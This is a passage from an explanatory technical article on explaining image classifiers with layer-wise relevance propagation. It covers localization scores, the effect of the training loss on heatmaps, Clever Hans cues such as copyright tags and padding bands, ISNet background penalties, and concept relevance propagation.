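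All the methods did worse on COCO. With all labels included, the contrastive LRP score fell from 85.2 to 53.3. Part of the gap may come from the network, because COCO scores rose by 10 to 15 points when the test included only labels the network predicted. But this restriction also removes the objects that are hardest to see, so we can't credit the whole gain to better explanations. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) also describes better-looking ResNet-50 heatmaps on VOC 2007 than on COCO 2014 for other explanation methods.

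The pointing game is a lenient test because it checks only where the heatmap's strongest pixel falls. If the strongest pixel on the dog has a relevance of 5 and a thousand pixels on the cat have 4.9 each, the "dog" heatmap still scores a hit. In a photograph of five people, the "person" heatmap scores a hit if its strongest pixel falls on any one of them.

In 2020, Nam and colleagues therefore also measured how much the highlighted region overlaps with the bounding boxes. They kept the pixels whose relevance exceeded the mean of the positive values, then divided the area this region shared with the boxes by the total area the two covered. For the ResNet-50 on VOC 2007, the contrastive step raised the average overlap of Excitation Backprop from 46% to 49% on all labels and from 45% to 56% on the difficult ones. So the contrastive step improves the highlighted region as well as the position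 of a single pixel, again mainly where objects are small and appear with other objects.

### How the training loss changes the heatmaps

The network's last layer can affect the heatmaps as much as the propagation rule does. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze the convolutions of pretrained ResNet-50s and trained only a new linear layer for ImageNet. They trained it once with cross-entropy, the usual loss for a softmax classifier, and once with binary cross-entropy.

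To test the heatmaps, they pasted photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how much of a class's positive relevance fell on the right photograph. In a 2×2 grid, a uniform map would score 25%. The LRP scores were:

| How the convolutions learned | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, from images and captions | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL, without labels | 48% | 66% |
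| MoCo v2, without labels | 50% | 80% |
| DINO, without labels | 52% | 92% |

Because each pair of networks had identical convolutions, the difference must come from the linear layer. Gairola and colleagues trace it to a freedom in the softmax that binary cross-entropy removes. Adding the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of every class changes each logit by the same amount:

$$(w_c + \Delta w)\cdot a = z_c + \Delta w \cdot a$$

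The softmax probabilities and the loss don't change, but LRP divides a different logit. The earlier linear layer with channels for dog faces, cat faces and fur shows the effect. Its weights for "dog" were 2, −1 and 1, its weights for "cat" were −1, 2 and 1, and each channel had an activation of 2. Adding 2 to both classes' weights for the two face channels gives these relevances for "dog":

| Linear layer | Dog faces | Cat faces | Fur | "Dog" logit | Softmax probability |
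|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Shifted | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 50% |

The cat's face changes from blue to red between the heatmaps of two classifiers that make identical predictions. Gairola and colleagues built such a pair of classifiers for a grid of photographs that included a bighorn sheep. The LRP heatmap for one classifier put 65.7% of its positive relevance on the correct photograph, and the heatmap for the other put 11.9% there.

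Binary cross-entropy would penalize the shifted layer. In a photograph with only a cat, where the channel activations are 0, 2 and 2, the original "dog" logit is 0 and the shifted one is 4. The shift raises the sigmoid probability of "dog" from 50% to 98%, which sharply increases the loss because there is no dog. To avoid such errors, the network has to keep the logits of absent classes low, which favors features specific to each class.

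This argument shows that cross-entropy doesn't determine where zero lies, but it doesn't fully explain the low scores. In plain gradient descent, the updates to the classes' weight vectors add up to zero, so training never moves them all in the same direction. The shift therefore comes from the initial weights, and small random weights shouldn't produce one as large as in the example. Gairola and colleagues present the shift as a hypothesis, and the measured improvement doesn't depend on it.

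Binary cross-entropy also did better in other tests. Models trained with it kept their predictions better when the team removed the least relevant pixels first, and most methods gave more concentrated heatmaps. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and pixel value times gradient, which improved consistently only on a special type of network. LRP's basic rule is equivalent to pixel value times gradient, so a better linear layer is evidently not enough if the rules applied below it produce noise.

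Changing the loss had little effect on accuracy. Gairola and colleagues give exact figures for three vision transformers. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points in one and 1.2 points in another, and rose by 0.4 points in the third.

For a network that already has a softmax, explaining the difference between two logits avoids the ambiguity without retraining, because the shift cancels.

Gairola and colleagues varied the depth of the new classifier on COCO. They measured the share of positive relevance inside the class's bounding boxes, which is Kohlbrenner and colleagues' μ. Replacing the single linear layer with two or three layers raised this share and improved classification. But extra depth with ordinary layers lowered the scores on the ImageNet grids. Only B-cos layers, which give more weight to inputs that closely match a neuron's weights, improved localization consistently on both datasets.

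Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned their VOC networks with binary cross-entropy from the start, so those networks' heatmaps should benefit from a well-defined zero. Their ImageNet networks came pretrained. Comparing the two sets of scores can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the photographs, masks and number of classes also differ.

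## Can a heatmap show that a classifier relies on the background?

If a heatmap for "horse" is red on a fence, the classifier may be using the fence as evidence, or the propagation rule may have put relevance in the wrong place. The positive-only rule often does this when a photograph contains several objects. We can't tell from the heatmap alone which explanation is right. To find out, we have to change the fence and see what happens to the "horse" logit.

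Suppose the "horse" logit is 3. If painting over the fence lowers it to −1, while painting over an equally large patch of grass only lowers it to 2.8, the fence mattered, and little of the drop comes from the damage done by painting. The fence can also be pasted into a photograph of a car. If the "horse" logit then rises from −4 to 1, the fence can count as evidence for a horse even without a horse in the picture.

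A logit that stays at 3 is harder to interpret, because the fence may be irrelevant, or the horse and the fence may each be enough on their own, so removing one makes no difference while the other remains. Kohlbrenner and colleagues occluded whole objects and whole backgrounds, but confirming that the classifier relies on a particular cue requires editing only that cue.

### The source tag on the horse photographs

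When a classifier succeeds by using an unintended cue, researchers call it a Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such cues, Hans had learned to read the questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing their faces.

The best-known case in image classification also involves horses. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used LRP to compare two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007. One was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that summarizes many small patches of an image in one long vector and passes it to a linear classifier. The other was a CaffeNet, which has neither the skip connections nor the batch normalization of a ResNet-50. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average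 precisions of 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the CaffeNet. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with horses above those without.)

In the heatmaps, the CaffeNet's relevance fell on the horse and its rider, while most of the Fisher vector model's relevance fell on the bottom left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset have such a tag. The tag also appears in the test photographs, so using it improved the model's test score.

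Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the model no longer recognized the horse, and it classified a picture of a sports car on a meadow as a horse once they added the tag. Removing the tag hardly changed CaffeNet's output or its heatmap.

The Fisher vector model may have been especially prone to this error because it also summarizes separate parts of the picture, such as its four quarters, so the linear classifier can weight one corner heavily. The same model recognized boats mainly by the water below them. Given a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane", whereas the outline of the wreck still contributed to the CaffeNet's score for "boat".

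To compare all 20 classes, both papers divide the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it. For example, if the box covers a quarter of the image and holds half of the positive relevance, the ratio is one third. The Fisher vector model generally had higher ratios than the CaffeNet, and its ratios were especially high for boats and aeroplanes. The CaffeNet's ratios were highest for furniture such as chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together.

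Without heatmaps, a researcher can also suspect the wrong cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that both classifiers recognized horses more often in photographs with hurdles. The heatmaps suggest that only the Fisher vector model used the hurdles. The CaffeNet's relevance fell on the horses and the riders' knees, so the pose of a jumping horse may explain its better results on those photographs. Editing the hurdles out of the photographs would be a stronger test of this explanation.

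### A cue that people overlooked

The CaffeNet had also learned an unintended cue. It needs square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded rectangular photographs by repeating their border pixels. Aeroplane photographs often show clear sky, which this padding extended into smooth blue bands, and the network learned to use those bands as evidence for "aeroplane".

The team had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps automatically. SpRAy shrinks each heatmap to a common size, here 20×20 cells, links it to the most similar heatmaps, and looks for groups that have few links to the rest. One small group of aeroplane heatmaps had strong relevance along the top and bottom borders.

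Lapuschkin and colleagues then tried five other ways of making the photographs square, including cropping, mirroring the image at its borders, and filling the borders with plain colors or random noise. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score for aeroplane photographs, and noise lowered it most. Noise also removed the relevance at the borders but left the middle of the heatmaps almost unchanged. In photographs without an aeroplane, borders of a suitable plain color raised the "aeroplane" score.

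The ratio of relevance outside the box to relevance inside it did not reveal this cue. "Aeroplane" was among the classes with the lowest ratios for the CaffeNet, because the network relied mainly on the aeroplanes and used the borders as extra evidence. A good average localization score can therefore hide a cue that affects only some photographs.

### Penalizing background relevance during training

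For residual and dense networks, the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers added the cue themselves. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, used such cues to test ISNet, which adds background relevance to the training loss. A mask of the object shows which relevance falls outside it, and the loss is

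$$L = (1-P)\,L_{\text{class}} + P\,L_{\text{heatmap}}$$

where the first term penalizes wrong predictions, the second penalizes background relevance of either sign, and *P* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The trained network needs neither masks nor heatmaps, so it runs as fast as an ordinary classifier.

The original ISNet makes a heatmap for every class, because a cue can change the prediction without affecting the winning logit. Suppose the logit for "pug" is 5 with or without a mark in the background, but the mark lowers the logit for "mastiff" from 6 to 3. The mark changes the prediction from "mastiff" to "pug", yet the heatmap for "pug" may show no relevance on the mark. A search for background cues in a softmax classifier should therefore include the heatmaps of rival classes.

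Making a heatmap for every class becomes slow when there are many classes. The faster version, which Bassi and colleagues published later in January 2024, needs only one or two heatmaps per image and comes in three variants:

- Dual ISNet starts from all the logits at once. It makes one heatmap with the epsilon rule and one with the positive-only rule, because with epsilon alone, background relevance from different classes could cancel.
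- Selective ISNet explains ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for the least likely class, where *p* is its softmax probability. This quantity depends on every logit.
- Stochastic ISNet explains one class chosen at random, and picks the highest-scoring class half of the time.

For a ResNet-50 with 120 classes, training took about a day, compared with an estimated two months for the original method.

The faster version also comes with a short program that applies the epsilon rule without special code for each network. It changes the gradient only at the ReLUs. If *a* is a ReLU's output and *G* the quantity that travels backwards, then

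$$G_{\text{in}} = \frac{a}{a+\varepsilon}\,G_{\text{out}}$$

Convolutions, additions and batch normalization use the ordinary gradient, and multiplying the final result by the pixel values gives the heatmap. With ε = 0, the heatmap is pixel value times gradient, as expected from the basic rule. The program works for any network whose hidden layers use only ReLUs, including the standard ResNets from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. The published experiments cover ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

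In the ResNet-18 test, the position of white pixels in the background gave away the digit in each training image. In the ResNet-50 test, a number in the background gave away the breed of a dog. Bassi and colleagues then tested the networks with the cue present, with the cue removed, and with a misleading cue that pointed to the wrong class:

| Network and training | Measure | Cue present | Cue removed | Cue misleading |
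|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | Accuracy | 100% | 65.4% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-18, Dual ISNet | Accuracy | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-18, Selective ISNet | Accuracy | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-18, Stochastic ISNet | Accuracy | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | AUC | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50, Dual ISNet | AUC | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50, Selective ISNet | AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
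| ResNet-50, Stochastic ISNet | AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

AUC measures how well the network separates pairs of breeds, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The ordinary ResNet-50 had learned almost nothing about dogs, because the numbers in the photographs were enough to identify the breeds in training. Dual and Stochastic ISNet did better than a ResNet-50 trained on photographs without the numbers, which reached 0.81. The masks may have helped by marking where the dogs were.

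When the loss used pixel value times gradient instead of LRP, the AUC was only 0.55 in all three tests. Bassi and colleagues attribute this to noise in the gradient of a deep network. The small ε in the LRP rule therefore made a large difference in this experiment.

The DenseNet-121 results follow the same pattern. One test in the original study used photographs of faces with an added geometric shape that indicated attributes such as smiling. With ordinary training, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the shape was removed and to 0.40 when it was misleading. With ISNet, the score was 0.81 in all three cases.

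ISNet also helped with cues that nobody had added on purpose. Chest X-rays from different hospitals often have different markings, and a network can use these to guess the diagnosis if each hospital supplied images of a different disease. For tuberculosis, an ordinary DenseNet-121 had an F1 score above 0.98 on X-rays from the training sources, but 0.57 on X-rays from elsewhere. ISNet scored 0.97 on the training sources and 0.74 elsewhere. These results are weaker evidence about any single cue than tests with deliberately added cues, because X-rays from different hospitals differ in many ways.

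Once a heatmap is part of the training loss, a clean background in it is no longer independent evidence that the classifier ignores the background. Bassi and colleagues report that classifiers trained with GAIN, which uses Grad-CAM heatmaps in a similar way, learned to produce heatmaps that hid their use of the background in X-rays. They argue that training on LRP heatmaps doesn't have this problem. The classifier's scores on images with the background cue removed support their argument better than the heatmaps do.

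### Separating a heatmap into channels

Even when a heatmap marks the right place, it doesn't show which feature the network used there. Red in the heatmap over a bird's head could come from the color of a stripe, its shape, or the eye next to it.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, makes a separate heatmap for each channel of a chosen layer. It runs LRP down to that layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the relevance of all the others to zero and continues to the pixels. If $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron *j* in the chosen layer, the basic rule for channel *k* becomes

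$$R_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j \in k} \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

LRP is linear in the relevance it starts from, so the heatmaps of all the channels at the output of a ResNet-50 bottleneck block add up to the ordinary heatmap. The channel heatmaps for a layer inside the residual branch don't add up to it, because some of the relevance bypasses that layer through the skip connection.

Achtibat and colleagues find out what a channel responds to by collecting the images in which it received the most relevance. High activation is a poorer guide, since a channel can respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the prediction. In their example of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly marks the head. The channel heatmaps show that dotted plumage contributed most to the prediction, and that other channels responded to a red spot and to black eyes.

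Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, extended CRP to networks that outline objects or draw boxes around them. Ordinary heatmaps add little for these networks because they often look like the predicted outline. One network they tested, DeepLabV3+, contains a ResNet-50 and was trained on Pascal VOC 2012. When it outlined a horse, one channel that contributed to the result responded to vertical bars, and that channel's heatmap marked a hurdle.

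Dreyer and colleagues gave each channel a context score, the fraction of its positive relevance that falls outside the object. They then replaced the backgrounds with noise and plain colors and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. For the network that uses ResNet-50, the correlation between the two measures was 0.68, slightly higher than the 0.63 for scores based on activations. But both measures depend on LRP, so the test doesn't directly show how much the background affected the network's output.

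Dreyer and colleagues did measure the output in another experiment, on an object detector called YOLOv6 that seemed to use dogs as evidence for frisbees. When they painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. They also switched off the channels for dogs, which lowered the "frisbee" logit by about 6% on average in photographs with a dog and had no significant effect in photographs without one. This average effect is small, so the one missed frisbee doesn't show that the detector usually misses frisbees when the dog is removed.

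Dreyer and colleagues switched off channels in order of relevance and measured how far the output fell, where a higher score means a better ranking. For the network with the ResNet-50, the epsilon rule scored 3.24, the positive-only rule 2.52 and a plain gradient 3.66. The epsilon rule also ranked channels better than the positive-only rule in Hatefi and colleagues' pruning experiment. Dreyer and colleagues still drew most of their heatmaps with the positive-only rule because those heatmaps contain less noise.

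### Cues on the object

All of these searches work best when the cue lies outside the object, because a cue on the object itself produces a heatmap that looks correct. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, the Fisher vector model recognized sheep by the texture of their wool, not by their shape. Little of its relevance fell outside the boxes, yet it might misclassify a woolen blanket as a sheep. ISNet's penalty wouldn't discourage this reliance on wool, because the wool lies inside the mask.

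A color cast over the whole photograph would be even harder to find in a heatmap, since its relevance could be spread thinly over every pixel. Changing the color of all the photographs and comparing the logits can reveal this cue without a heatmap, but only after someone has thought to test color.

SpRAy reduces the number of heatmaps that people have to inspect, but someone still has to recognize what the heatmaps in a group have in common. It also compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it should detect a tag that is always in the same corner more easily than one that moves around. CRP gives people more information by adding example images for each channel. Achtibat and colleagues report that it had advantages over several kinds of ordinary heatmap in a user study, though they also developed the method. A person still has to decide whether a channel that responds to vertical bars is responding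 to a hurdle, a fence or the horse's legs.
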